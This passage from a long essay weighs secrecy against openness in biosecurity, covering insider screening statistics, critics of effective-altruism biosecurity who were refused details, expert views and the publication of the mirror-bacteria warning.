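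That figure would be more useful with a count of the innocent employees who had also worried somebody. Divorce, illness and overwork can make a harmless person behave strangely, and NSABB expected most worrying behaviour to have a temporary personal cause. Warning signs also help only if someone reports them. Bunn and Sagan describe Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear power plants before his arrest in Yemen for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He had openly made militant remarks to fellow union members, and apparently none of them reported him.

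People may report more concerns if doing so doesn't automatically ruin a colleague's career. The Council's committee described a pilots' union in which trained volunteers deal with worries about a colleague's fitness to fly. The volunteers work independently of the airline's managers, keep no written records and can refer the pilot to a mental health expert. A small research group could copy this much more easily than it could run a polygraph programme. NSABB added that students may be reluctant to report senior scientists, so a group should decide in advance who handles concerns about its leader.

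*Seven science-based commandments for understanding and countering insider threats*, a more recent overview of about 35 years of research, reports that some threats are now better understood but significant gaps remain.

### Rare malice and common carelessness

Even a good test works poorly when the people it is meant to find are very rare. The Council's committee illustrated this with an imaginary lie detector test of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. If the test is sensitive enough to catch eight spies, about 1,598 loyal employees also fail it. If the examiners reduce the false alarms to about 40, eight of the spies pass.

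Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is dangerous, and a screen catches 80% of dangerous people but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 applicants, it flags 80 of the 100 dangerous people and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Less than 2% of the people it flags are dangerous. These figures are invented, and they are generous because neither review found a screen for malice that works this well.

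A screen this accurate would do far better at finding careless people, because there are more of them. The table compares the two cases for 100,000 applicants, assuming one in five is careless.

| What the screen looks for | People who have it | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice, 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| Carelessness, 1 in 5 | 20,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 80% |

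The screen for malice does reduce the risk. About one in 4,700 of the people who pass is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 before screening. If the material could cause a catastrophe and there are plenty of good applicants, a group might reasonably turn away 62 harmless people to keep out one dangerous person. It should not treat those 62 as suspects or tell other groups that they failed a security check.

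For a group with 20 applicants, the benefit is small. On these figures, the chance that any of the 20 is dangerous is only 2%, and the screen will wrongly flag one harmless person on average. The people it rejects may also be hard to replace. The Council's committee noted that few candidates may be qualified for a senior research post, and that a rejected applicant may stay in the same small field with a grievance.

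A second check on the people flagged by the first would help, provided the two make independent mistakes. If the second check is as accurate as the first, it flags 64 of the 80 dangerous people and about 250 of the 4,995 harmless ones, so about 20% of those who fail both are dangerous. But the group now misses 36 of the 100 dangerous people instead of 20. Two checks are also often less independent than they look. For example, an interview by a member and a reference from that member's friend may both measure how well the applicant fits in.

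### References, trial periods and gradual access

A small group that mainly fears carelessness can check for it more cheaply than by using a psychological test. NSABB thought a person's work history helped somewhat to predict their later conduct. It advised laboratories to speak to previous employers in person instead of relying on letters of reference, and to check public records of scientific misconduct.

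The case of Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, shows why reference letters are a weak check. For years he had openly defended suicide bombers and done his job very badly, yet all his formal evaluations were positive. Bunn and Sagan explain that his colleagues knew he would soon move to another base, and that the army had a phrase, "packaged for export", for giving someone a good review to get rid of them. A former employer may be franker on the phone, especially if the caller asks about particular events.

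Even a good referee may not know whether an applicant is discreet. They only know about leaks that came to light, and may never have given the applicant sensitive information. A reference is better evidence of general habits, such as whether the applicant admits mistakes and follows procedures they find tedious.

A trial period lets a group see such habits for itself, as MIRI did with its interns. Suppose one newcomer in five is careless, and that a careless newcomer has a 20% chance of making a noticeable slip each month, while a careful one has a 2% chance. After six months, about 7% of the people who have never slipped are careless, down from 20%. About 11% of the careful people have also slipped at least once, so a group that dismisses people for a first mistake would lose some of them. It would also teach the others to hide their mistakes, which Conjecture tried to avoid by being lenient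 about accidents.

The calculation depends on the group noticing slips. It can notice when a newcomer posts something in the wrong channel, but not what they tell their flatmates. Some indirect evidence still favours watching for minor slips. The Council's committee noted that people who commit one kind of misconduct at work tend to commit other kinds, so someone who ignores minor rules may well ignore important ones too. Neither 2009 review measured whether a trial period reduces leaks of ideas.

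A trial is much weaker against a malicious person, who can behave well for six months if they want the access enough. It can also make the group overconfident, because people come to like someone they have worked with and then assume that person is trustworthy.

With gradual access, newcomers start with material that would do little harm if it spread and see more as they show good judgment. This resembles tiered access, in which a group sorts material by danger and requires more of requesters at each higher level. Both 2009 reviews recommended ranking select agents by danger, though NSABB offered shortening the list as an alternative. The Council's committee suggested that, with such a ranking, only people working with the most dangerous group might need extra checks such as a drug test. The United States now has a top tier for the agents that pose the greatest risk of misuse.

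The main advantage of gradual access is that the group doesn't have to judge anyone correctly at the start. A newcomer who is careless in the first few months can leak only the least sensitive material. BlueDot's participants start with material of this kind: history, published research and imaginary viruses.

The method works less well when the secret is a single idea, which can't be revealed in parts. A group could show a newcomer other, less dangerous ideas first, but handling those well is only partial evidence of how the person will handle a more exciting one. People can also change after they reach the top level. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had been a trusted employee there for many years.

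## Critics who were refused the details in biosecurity

Under gradual access, newcomers can expect to see more as people come to trust them. In 2023 several people complained that this was not happening in biosecurity within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some of its members work on preventing global biological catastrophes. The critics could not see the reasons behind the field's priorities, so they could not tell whether the few who knew those reasons were right.

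### Deference, approved projects and unexplained advice

In *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* (2023), Nadia Mir-Montazeri pointed out that even senior people disagree about what is hazardous, which makes it hard for junior people to learn what they may discuss. Senior colleagues can't easily correct them without spreading the idea further, so juniors tend to adopt their seniors' conclusions without understanding the reasons.

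By Mir-Montazeri's account, Open Philanthropy in effect controlled all efforts to build up the EA biosecurity community. Its staff were especially cautious about information hazards and had too little time to talk with juniors, who therefore had little chance to learn their reasoning, let alone criticise it. She disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded her research, so she had some reason to soften her criticism.

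A biosecurity researcher who read her draft thought many juniors had settled on a "gospel" of a few approved projects. People kept asking this researcher whether they would work on protective equipment or on ultraviolet light, which can disinfect air. Another researcher replied to the post, saying they had chosen ultraviolet light partly to avoid keeping secrets and might have done more good working on something easier to misuse. They added that juniors on secret projects can't show their work to future employers.

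These are only two people's impressions, and the approved projects may be popular because they work against many diseases. But someone junior who isn't told what the threats are can't tell whether a project is popular for that reason or because it is safe to discuss.

Secrecy also makes policy advice harder to justify. Mir-Montazeri gives the example of a stockpile of powered respirators, which blow filtered air to the wearer. Buying them for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each. They last about five years, so the stockpile would cost roughly $8 billion a year, not counting storage. A government would want to know what threat makes ordinary masks inadequate, and its advisers might be unwilling to say.

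One commenter recommended arguing for each policy on the least hazardous grounds. Natural pandemics justify stockpiling basic equipment and laboratory accidents justify developing better equipment, so advocates would rarely need to mention deliberate attacks. This is practical, but it doesn't determine how many expensive respirators to buy, because that depends on how bad the worst threat is. Officials also may not hear the advocate's main reason.

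One of Mir-Montazeri's mentors thought unexplained advice was already causing a backlash against EA. When a reader asked for examples, Tessa Alexanian, co-author of the guidance for newcomers, offered some links but described them as examples of suspicion or criticism rather than a backlash. The reader was not convinced that secrecy had caused even that.

### David Thorstad asks what the threat is

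David Thorstad, a philosopher who writes the blog Reflective Altruism, thought that leading effective altruists had exaggerated the danger. In July 2023 he wrote that he had asked high-ranking people in the movement, including some who worked in biosecurity, what the threat was supposed to be. They replied that the details were an information hazard. He suggested that they take their concerns to a leading government health agency, or even the CIA, for independent evaluation, and by his account they refused that too. One said they understood why he couldn't believe them without a detailed argument and could accept that.

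Thorstad doesn't name these people, so their own account is missing. They may have feared giving a government ideas for weapons, since states have run the largest biological weapons programmes. That would be a better reason to avoid the CIA than to avoid a health agency.

Without the details, Thorstad had to work from public sources. He explains in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023) that he first collected experts' reasons for doubting the risk and then checked whether effective altruists' published arguments overcame them. He examined *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at 1 in 30. An existential catastrophe is one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

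Thorstad found mostly familiar facts about laboratory accidents and old weapons programmes. Ord describes how the Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists to turn diseases into weapons, but he leaves out how far they fell short. Thorstad quotes a weapons expert who concluded that they never produced anything that would have changed the outcome of even one battle. Thorstad also cites a thousand-page report that the US government commissioned in 2014 on research that can make pathogens more dangerous. The worst outcome it modelled was 80 million deaths, which would be horrific but is about 1% of humanity.

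Readers also found weaknesses in his argument. One objected that evidence about amateur biology in 2023 is of little use for predicting what amateurs will be able to do in 2085. Another thought he had too little evidence to claim that most experts were deeply sceptical, because he had relied in one earlier post on a few research groups, two of them connected.

*We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* calls for a proper survey of experts, because Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $290 million for biosecurity and is especially concerned about engineered pandemics. In one forecasting tournament, people with strong forecasting records put the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at about 14% of the risk from nuclear war, while specialists put it at 1.8 times the nuclear risk. A survey could show whether the insiders'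 views are unusual without anyone having to reveal a threat.

Thorstad could argue that the public case for 1 in 30 was weak, but he couldn't show that the true risk was small, because insiders could always reply that their best reasons were secret. The insiders couldn't use those reasons to persuade outsiders either. One organiser of an EA group wrote that members who would suit biosecurity, including biologists and engineers, often dismissed it because neither they nor the organiser could see what specialists were worried about.

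The organiser suggested publishing a few credible threats that would not be hazardous to publish. Alexanian doubted this would work, since a description detailed enough to convince a sceptic would probably be too dangerous to release. Critics now have more to examine than Thorstad did. Scientists have since openly discussed at least one extreme threat, mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. In an interview recorded in August 2025, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, put the risk of human extinction from a biological catastrophe in our lifetimes at 1% to 3% and explained how he would reduce it.

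### What the defenders say

Bakerlee and Alexanian would bet that decisions about priorities rarely depend on exactly how a speculative future threat would work. Gregory Lewis similarly argued in an earlier forum discussion that less hazardous information was enough for most decisions, except perhaps those of people who direct a lot of money or many careers.

This is convincing for a student choosing between masks and air filters, but less so as an answer to Thorstad, who was asking whether the whole danger was as large as its funders believed. The size of the danger depends on how hard an attack would be, and therefore on the details. Lewis's exception covers the funders but not anyone who wants to check their judgment.

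Another defence is that much of the secrecy is unrelated to information hazards. A grant-maker at Effective Giving, which advises donors, told Mir-Montazeri that the organisation could share far more of its biosecurity work. It had not done so partly because writing takes time and partly because it worried about prospective donors and its public image. The grant-maker thought these obstacles were easier to overcome than information hazards, and that people could safely compare strategies for well-defined goals, such as maintaining the norm against biological weapons.

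That explains the secrecy but hardly justifies it. If a group withholds some harmless material because it is too busy to share it, and also withholds dangerous material out of caution, an outsider can't tell which reason applies in a given case.

### How the experts divide

Insiders disagree about secrecy too. 80,000 Hours interviewed eleven anonymous experts, including government policymakers, grant-makers and researchers. Only some were effective altruists. 80,000 Hours announced the series in *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?* (October 2024), about a year after the interviews. Roughly four of the eleven wanted more openness, three stressed caution, and the others fell somewhere in between. 80,000 Hours chose people it considered trustworthy, so the count is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

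One expert who wanted more openness had found it surprisingly hard, when starting out, even to learn what problem the field was trying to solve. Another said that the US government treats companies that make DNA to order as untrusted outsiders. These companies are supposed to catch and stop dangerous orders, but the government gives them only some of the sequences it believes to be dangerous.

A cryptographic system called SecureDNA can help with that problem by screening a DNA order without showing the company the list of hazards or revealing the order to anyone else. But it only has to return a yes or no, which wouldn't be enough for a critic who has to follow the argument.

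The harshest comments came from an anonymous expert who, unlike Thorstad, had seen some of the secret material and was usually unimpressed by it. The expert said that a few people had used concern about information hazards to gain great power in biosecurity. In the areas the expert could check, the expert thought these people made too many mistakes to deserve that much trust. The expert suspected that they were also badly wrong about some threats, but couldn't say which, and kept their secrets anyway. This is one person's judgment, and the people criticised may reason better about their own speciality than about other subjects.

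One of the more cautious experts complained about colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining exactly how to misuse it. Another recalled that in the early 1940s even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret, and wanted biosecurity to recruit more specialists but never become a mass movement.

Before sharing anything, a third asked whether sharing was necessary to inspire action, whether the listener had the power to act, and whether the listener was discreet. These questions are sensible for an official or a vaccine developer. But even a discreet critic would often fail the first two, because his contribution might be to say that no action is needed.

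The experts also disagree about how much attackers could learn from researchers. One who favoured openness argued that anyone capable of using an idea could find it in the literature, and that anyone else would struggle to use it. Lewis disagrees, because an ordinary terrorist may miss an idea that seems obvious to researchers and then learn it from them.

### Why biosecurity can't copy computer security

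Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who had worked in biosecurity for about a year, compared the field with computer security in August 2023. Computer security researchers look for weaknesses, publish them in detail and teach others to find more. They may keep quiet for, say, 90 days so the software's maker can fix the problem. If someone tells them they don't need to know something, they try to work it out for themselves. Kaufman thinks this culture has helped computer security a great deal, and that people used to it will find biosecurity's secrecy strange and perhaps "rotten".

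He attributes the difference to how easily a weakness can be fixed once someone finds it. A software company can repair its product, programmers can avoid repeating the mistake, and users can often protect themselves cheaply. The human body can't be updated like software. A defence against one disease may take years to develop, and a general defence may be impossible or extremely expensive.

Kaufman asks readers to imagine a world with driverless cars and robot surgeons in which computer security never developed as a field. Everything runs on old software that nobody understands any more, and the world survives because the people able to attack it prefer to do other things. If people there started publishing weaknesses, as is common today, it would go badly. He concludes that biosecurity's level of caution is about right, though he regrets this, partly because open discussion would make it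 easier to compare biosecurity with other causes.

This helps explain why the experts disagree. One of them decided to publicise the risks raised by an experiment that recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, because governments could adopt policies to reduce those risks. Publicity is easier to defend when somebody can fix the problem, because otherwise it mostly helps attackers.

But the comparison is a better argument against finding and publishing new weaknesses than against letting a critic check an old claim. Thorstad wanted to know whether the danger was as great as people said, and he was willing to let an agency check. If the danger turned out to be exaggerated, there would be less to fix. Kaufman's point still matters if the critic leaks the details, because a biological weakness may go unfixed for years.

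### An admission test for a critic

A group can weigh these considerations with a rough calculation. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the group is wrong about something important, a 40% chance that the critic would find the mistake if there is one, and a 2% chance that he would leak the material. Let *C* be the value of correcting the mistake and *H* the expected harm of a leak, given that most leaks may do no harm.

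Admitting the critic has an expected benefit of 0.3 × 0.4 × *C*, or 0.12*C*, and an expected harm of 0.02*H*. So it is worth admitting him if the benefit of the correction is more than a sixth of the harm of a leak.

The group could also show him a redacted version. Suppose this halves his chance of finding the mistake, to 20%, and cuts the harm of a leak to a tenth. The expected benefit is then 0.06*C* and the expected harm is 0.002*H*, so the threshold for *C* falls to a thirtieth of *H*.

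Redaction has a lower threshold, but sharing the full version is better if the correction is worth more than 0.3*H*, because the critic's better chance of finding the mistake then outweighs the extra risk. The table shows the expected gain or loss from each choice, with the harm of a full leak set at 1,000 units.

| Value of the correction | Full access | Redacted access | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
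| 20 | −17.6 | −0.8 | Refuse |
| 100 | −8 | +4 | Redact |
| 200 | +4 | +10 | Redact |
| 500 | +40 | +28 | Full access |

Redaction would have been awkward in Thorstad's case because he doubted that an attack could do as much damage as people feared, and a careful editor would probably remove the technical details relevant to that question. If the redacted version left him only a 2% chance of finding a mistake, its threshold would rise to a third, which is worse than the threshold for full access.

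His suggestion of an outside agency looks better. If government scientists had a 60% chance of finding a mistake and a 0.5% chance of leaking, the threshold would be 1/36, lower than for showing a redacted version to the original critic. These figures are invented, but the agency would have people who know virology, while a philosopher is better placed to notice a gap in an argument than an error in virology.

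The test doesn't account for overconfidence. The group has to estimate its own chance of being wrong, and an overconfident group will set it too low. If it says 5% instead of 30%, it will admit the critic only if the correction is worth more than the whole harm of a leak. The test also doesn't account for the fact that the group may ignore a critic who is right. If it listens only half the time, the threshold for full access doubles from a sixth to a third.

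The critic can be wrong too. Suppose that when the group is right, he has a 10% chance of talking it into a mistake that does as much harm as a correction would do good. This reduces the benefit by 0.07*C* and raises the threshold from a sixth to two-fifths.

A single figure for the risk of leaks is also too simple, because a critic is more likely to talk if he decides that the danger is exaggerated. The leak may do little harm if he is right, but it could do all the harm the group feared if he has misjudged the danger.

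However, the test doesn't count the benefit of a critic reading the evidence and finding nothing wrong. If a known sceptic like Thorstad had read it and changed his mind, outsiders would have had a much better reason to believe the insiders. The test also leaves out the harm done by refusing him, since he then told his readers that there was a secret, which is a mild attention hazard.

### A manual, a hotline and a closed forum

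In her post, Mir-Montazeri proposed a manual explaining what is hazardous, a hotline for newcomers, and a secure online forum with controlled admission, without calling for less caution. The forum was the most ambitious proposal because it would let newcomers see and question their seniors' reasons.

She thought Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance was a good start on a manual, but it didn't cover blog posts, tweets or conversations with AI models. Alexanian knew of people she respected who would object to it, some because they wanted much more formal rules and others because they thought it already encouraged too much deference.

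RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, from October 2025, sets out a more formal process. Before submitting a proposal, the project's leader fills in a form that takes under 30 minutes. A longer form, which takes about an hour, is due within eight weeks of the project's start and no later than its midpoint. The team fills in both again at the end, in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard. Scores for likelihood and impact place the project in one of four risk groups, and an independent body can review the result.

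Because the forms require written reasons, a junior colleague could learn from them if the group let her read them. The independent body would also let at least one outsider examine the material properly. But if the project's leader answers "no" to the opening question about hazards, and managers agree, nobody needs to complete the rest of that form, so the process depends on the leader recognising a hazard. It also deals mainly with what to publish, and critics like Thorstad usually want to see material that nobody intends to publish.

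The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, advises funders to consider what would happen if someone misused the information a project produced, according to HSToday's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Issues Guidance for Funders on Assessing Biosafety and Biosecurity*. This guidance might lead more funders to judge hazards themselves instead of leaving that to one dominant grant-maker, though it gives outsiders no new access.

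Mir-Montazeri imagined the hotline as a trusted person whom newcomers could text at any time to ask whether something was hazardous. The contact form in Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance partly serves this purpose. Newcomers may prefer to use it anonymously because Bakerlee, unlike Alexanian, worked for a funder, Open Philanthropy.

The US government tried something similar with NSABB, which it originally meant to give on-call help with difficult experiments, according to work that *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* cites. People rarely consulted the board, and it has not offered this help since a controversy over bird flu research in 2012. Newcomers may be readier to text someone they know than scientists were to approach a federal board. Even a popular hotline would mostly help people with questions about their own ideas, and they would not learn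 from it why their seniors hold the views they do.

A closed forum could do that if senior people had time to write there, but it would also have many readers. If each of 50 members has a 2% chance of leaking, the leak formula gives about a 64% chance of at least one leak. Redacted arguments would therefore suit the forum better than full details.

There is no public sign that anyone has built such a forum for biosecurity, and the existing channels have other purposes. Food Safety Magazine's *Cybersecurity and Food Defense* describes how BIO-ISAC, an organisation that shares security information about biology, arranged closed briefings on bird flu for government agencies and companies that could act on the information. *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (2025) publicly reports biosecurity groups' new publications and events, which helps reduce secrecy about harmless information.

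The Oxford Biosecurity Group's Slack may be the nearest thing to a closed forum. People apply to join the group's talent database, and those accepted can also join the Slack (Lin BL, 2026, *Announcing the Oxford Biosecurity Group Talent Database*). The announcement doesn't mention sensitive material. The database is for people who want to lead biosecurity projects or start organisations, so someone who doubts that the projects are needed has little reason to apply.

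## Mirror bacteria: a closed circle that widened until it published

At least one biosecurity worry, about mirror bacteria, was first discussed by a handful of people and later shared with scientists generally. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth relies almost entirely on one version of each. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made, would be made of the opposite versions. Immune systems and predators recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants and spread with little to stop them.

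In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria in *Science*. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, recommended that nobody create these organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. A 299-page technical report accompanied the article. Two of the 38 were Nobel laureates, and several had once hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves.

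### A warning that lay in the open

The basic danger had been public for decades. Smith (2025), in *Mirror Image Biology*, a talk at the US National Academies, cited a 1992 letter to *Science* pointing out that mirror life would be immune to attack by ordinary life. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, identify the writers as two chemists at Purdue University, who told anyone hoping to build such life to think it through first. *Wired* magazine mentioned the danger in 2010. But mirror life seemed so remote that nobody did a thorough analysis.

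In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the National Science Foundation to fund, and they picked mirror bacteria. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, attended and recalls in Ornes (2026), *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that everybody thought the idea was cool. The group included no immunologists or infectious disease specialists. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and her colleagues then shared about $4 million in grants to pursue the idea.

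The warning had been public for 27 years, but the people best placed to act on it still didn't take it seriously, which shows that making an idea public doesn't guarantee that anyone qualified will examine it.

### How the circle widened

In the same year, unknown to the workshop's participants, Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biosecurity risks that included mirror life. Someone on its biosecurity team, unnamed in the published accounts, had suggested the topic. Esvelt grew worried, but he was not an expert in all the relevant fields. In February 2022, at a restaurant outside Washington, he described his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, hoping to hear that he had missed something.

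Relman took the argument to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew well, hoping one of them would find the flaw. By his account, none did. He says the early conversations stayed quiet because the participants didn't want to cause needless alarm or sound like crackpots. That fear of embarrassment would have applied even if the information had been harmless.

Relman then worked with Jack Szostak, a chemist at the University of Chicago, and a group that included Adamala. By late 2023 and early 2024, the group was making an organised effort to get experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

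Adamala changed her mind slowly. In *Don't Make Mirror Life*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she said she began talking to biosafety and biosecurity specialists at about the time she was starting the project. She knew little immunology or evolutionary biology, and she thinks she may have avoided looking too hard at the dangers because the work excited her. Common Dreams, citing the *Guardian*, dates her change of course to 2023, while Zadeh writes in *The Doomsday Organism* that her team noticed the danger around 2024. Both dates may be fair if the change was as gradual as she describes. She and her colleagues later chose not to renew the grant.

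Glass learned of the concern in early 2024, when Relman and James Wagstaff, a structural biologist at Open Philanthropy, visited him to discuss whether his methods could one day produce mirror life. At first he thought it couldn't be real, but he began to feel ill as they went through the arguments. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was also unworried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after considering the earlier steps by which the body detects an invader. The group brought in plant scientists, including Nicholas Talbot and Jonathan Jones of The Sainsbury Laboratory, because crops and forests might also be at risk.

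The group needed so many specialists because no one field covered the whole problem. Glass says that chemists hadn't realised how close synthetic biologists were to building cells, and that biologists hadn't realised chemists could make such large mirror molecules. A strict need-to-know rule might have defeated the exercise, because the immunologist would have been asked only about immunity and the chemist only about synthesis, and neither would have seen how their answers fitted together.

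In mid-2024 Szostak and Glass began chairing a formal working group. Around then it was joined by James Smith, who now directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that works on the risk. He told 80,000 Hours that he dropped his other work within two weeks of hearing about the problem, then flew around the United States to meet the main participants and helped recruit more. Members from China, Japan, Europe and the United States argued over the wording in a single Google document, which Conjecture's rules for secret projects would have discouraged. A surviving manuscript of the article has "Confidential: Not for Further Circulation" on every page.

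Before publishing, the group briefed people at the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations, and the governments of Britain and Singapore. It reached the Chinese government indirectly. A few weeks before the article came out, Glass also told the security committee of a synthetic biology consortium, whose members had to keep quiet until publication.

The concern therefore stayed private for about two years and ten months after Esvelt told Relman, or for up to about five years counting from Esvelt's funding. The large working group kept it private for only about half a year. By Conjecture's leak formula, 38 people who are each 98% reliable have a 54% chance of leaking a secret, but nobody has reported a damaging leak. These people also had an easier task than Conjecture's staff because they expected to publish soon, which left less time for a leak.

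The accounts leave out much that another group would want to copy. They describe how experts introduced and persuaded one another, mostly inviting people they knew or knew of, but don't mention any formal vetting. They also don't explain who could veto a new member, whether anyone signed a nondisclosure agreement, or how many people heard the argument, stayed unconvinced and declined to sign the paper. That last number matters most because the authors write that most of them began as sceptics. This is good evidence that the argument is persuasive, but it would be stronger with a count of the sceptics who remained unconvinced.

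### The two reasons for publishing

The group acknowledged in the technical report that releasing it would draw attention to something potentially destructive, and that publicity isn't always the best response to a threat, but gave two reasons for publishing anyway.

The first was that well-meaning scientists would otherwise probably build the organism. Many researchers had wanted to, and public funders in several countries had supported work in that direction. An accident could then do irreversible harm. Some of the most dangerous changes might come from people trying to be helpful, for example by making the bacteria easier to feed in a laboratory.

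The second was that the project was still too hard for anyone to do secretly. Success within a decade would need an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled people, a large budget and free access to specialised supplies. So disclosure would tell attackers little they could use soon, and would stop honest scientists and funders from unknowingly helping them. The barriers could stay high if researchers refrained from making certain components and governments monitored sales of certain materials. But ordinary scientific progress would lower the barriers, so the discussion had to start early.

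The two reasons are in slight tension, because the organism has to be easy enough to make that science would eventually produce it, and too hard for a malicious group to make. Both can be true of something that thousands of cooperating researchers might achieve over 20 years. But this combination is fairly unusual, and most dangerous ideas that a small group is likely to have will fail one of the two conditions.

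### What the reasons depend on

The case for publishing a warning about mirror bacteria depends heavily on the risk that well-meaning scientists would otherwise create them. Suppose that without a warning there is a 20% chance that they do so before anyone notices the danger, and that a warning cuts this to 5%. If an accident and an attack would be equally bad, publishing is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of a deliberate attack by more than about 15 percentage points. But for most misuse ideas, no well-meaning person would ever build the thing, so a warning prevents no accidents and only the defences it leads to can justify publishing.

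Adamala says that even if everyone then working on mirror cells had quietly stopped after a private warning from the group, someone else would have found the project just as appealing. The people who needed the warning included students who hadn't yet chosen a field, so no access list could have covered them all.

She also considered going straight to the government and frightening officials into banning the work. She thought this would fail unless scientists supported the ban, so the group set out to persuade them first.

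Persuasion worked partly because the builders had little to lose. Mirror bacteria were not yet a product, and Adamala points out that nobody was going to lose billions by giving them up. Their main practical use would be making mirror molecules for drugs, which chemists can often make in other ways. The same approach would work much less well for an idea that advances AI capabilities, because an engineer who reads that a new training method is dangerously effective has a good reason to try it, and so does their employer.

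The second reason is weaker than the first. Smith reports estimates that creating mirror life would cost $500 million to $1 billion, starting from the science of late 2025. That is too much for a lone terrorist but not for a government. He also thinks the usual forecast of 10 to 30 years doesn't allow enough for AI speeding up the work. George Church, a Harvard geneticist and one of the 38 authors, goes further, saying that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from the published science. If he is right, the barriers are lower than the report suggests, but the report also revealed less, because an attacker could have found much of the material elsewhere.

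Published information also lasts longer than the barriers. A reader in 2044 will still have the report and may have far better tools. Smith argues that scientists should pause research on mirror life because they can always resume it later but can't unlearn a discovery. The same argument applies to publishing a warning, since nobody can withdraw that either. The group's best reply is that waiting also had risks, because enabling research would have continued in the meantime. But its second reason then depends on governments and scientists putting safeguards in place before the work gets easy.

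### What open discussion brought

Agreement came quickly on the main point, that mirror life should not be created. A statement against it drew nearly 100 signatures in February 2025, at a meeting marking 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on rules for early genetic engineering. Conferences followed in Paris and Manchester, and in September the US National Academies held the workshop where Smith spoke. A bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations' science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. The Sloan Foundation and other large funders said they would not fund research leading to them.

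In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for clear red lines. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a regional news report, the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy in July to prevent anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, and another international conference was held in Singapore on 28 September. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* then argued for global rules and for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, without restricting useful mirror molecules.

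Binding rules have been slower to arrive. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, observes that preventing mirror life is proving harder than the broad agreement against it would suggest. Researchers disagree mainly about how far work should go short of a living cell. Adamala and Glass would stop before making a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image copy of the part of a cell that builds proteins. Others want one because it could make new drugs more efficiently.

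The warning has also failed to reach some of the people it was meant for. In October 2025, Zadeh attended a panel on mirror life at a large synthetic biology competition in Paris, where student teams show their work. In a quick poll, most of the audience had heard of the term only briefly or not at all, though about a third had read about it extensively. The audience had chosen to attend the event's only talk on the subject, ten months after the article appeared. If the first reason for publishing was to reach future builders, one article in *Science* was not enough. But if many students missed the warning, it may also have made less impression on attackers than the group feared.

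### The scientists who think the alarm premature

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has worked for a decade towards a mirror ribosome. He argues that mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that it is too early for a broad moratorium on basic research that might have medical benefits. He wants people to distinguish mirror molecules from mirror life and to write general guidelines for all unnatural molecules and organisms. Zhu has an obvious interest, since a ban on mirror ribosomes would end his project, but he also knows better than almost anyone how hard the work is. Glass replies that if Zhu's laboratory succeeds, the forecast of 10 to 30 years will have to change.

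Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror bacteria pose much danger. When the article came out, he said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that they would be at a severe competitive disadvantage and would not survive well. He has since ranked them about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity. He thinks they would struggle to find food among well-adapted rivals, and he worries about what else restricting research 25 years ahead of a problem might prevent.

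The authors did consider food, and concluded that many environments contain enough nutrients that have no handedness, which ordinary and mirror bacteria could use equally well. McCarty and Moorhouse calculate that even if a mirror population grew by only 10% a day, the descendants of one cell could outnumber all the bacteria now on Earth in about two years, provided they never ran short of nutrients. Ellington disputes roughly that assumption, so the calculation shows why the food supply matters but doesn't settle whether it would be sufficient.

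Adamala partly agrees with Ellington. She calls mirror life an underdog and says that, if she had to bet, she would bet on ordinary life eventually finding a way to eat it, but she isn't willing to take the risk. Much of the dispute is therefore about the burden of proof. Ellington wants better evidence of danger before anyone restricts research, while the authors want better evidence of safety before anyone builds the organism. The authors have the stronger case about building the organism, because it seems to offer so little. Their case is weaker when applied to a mirror ribosome, which can't reproduce by itself and might be medically useful.

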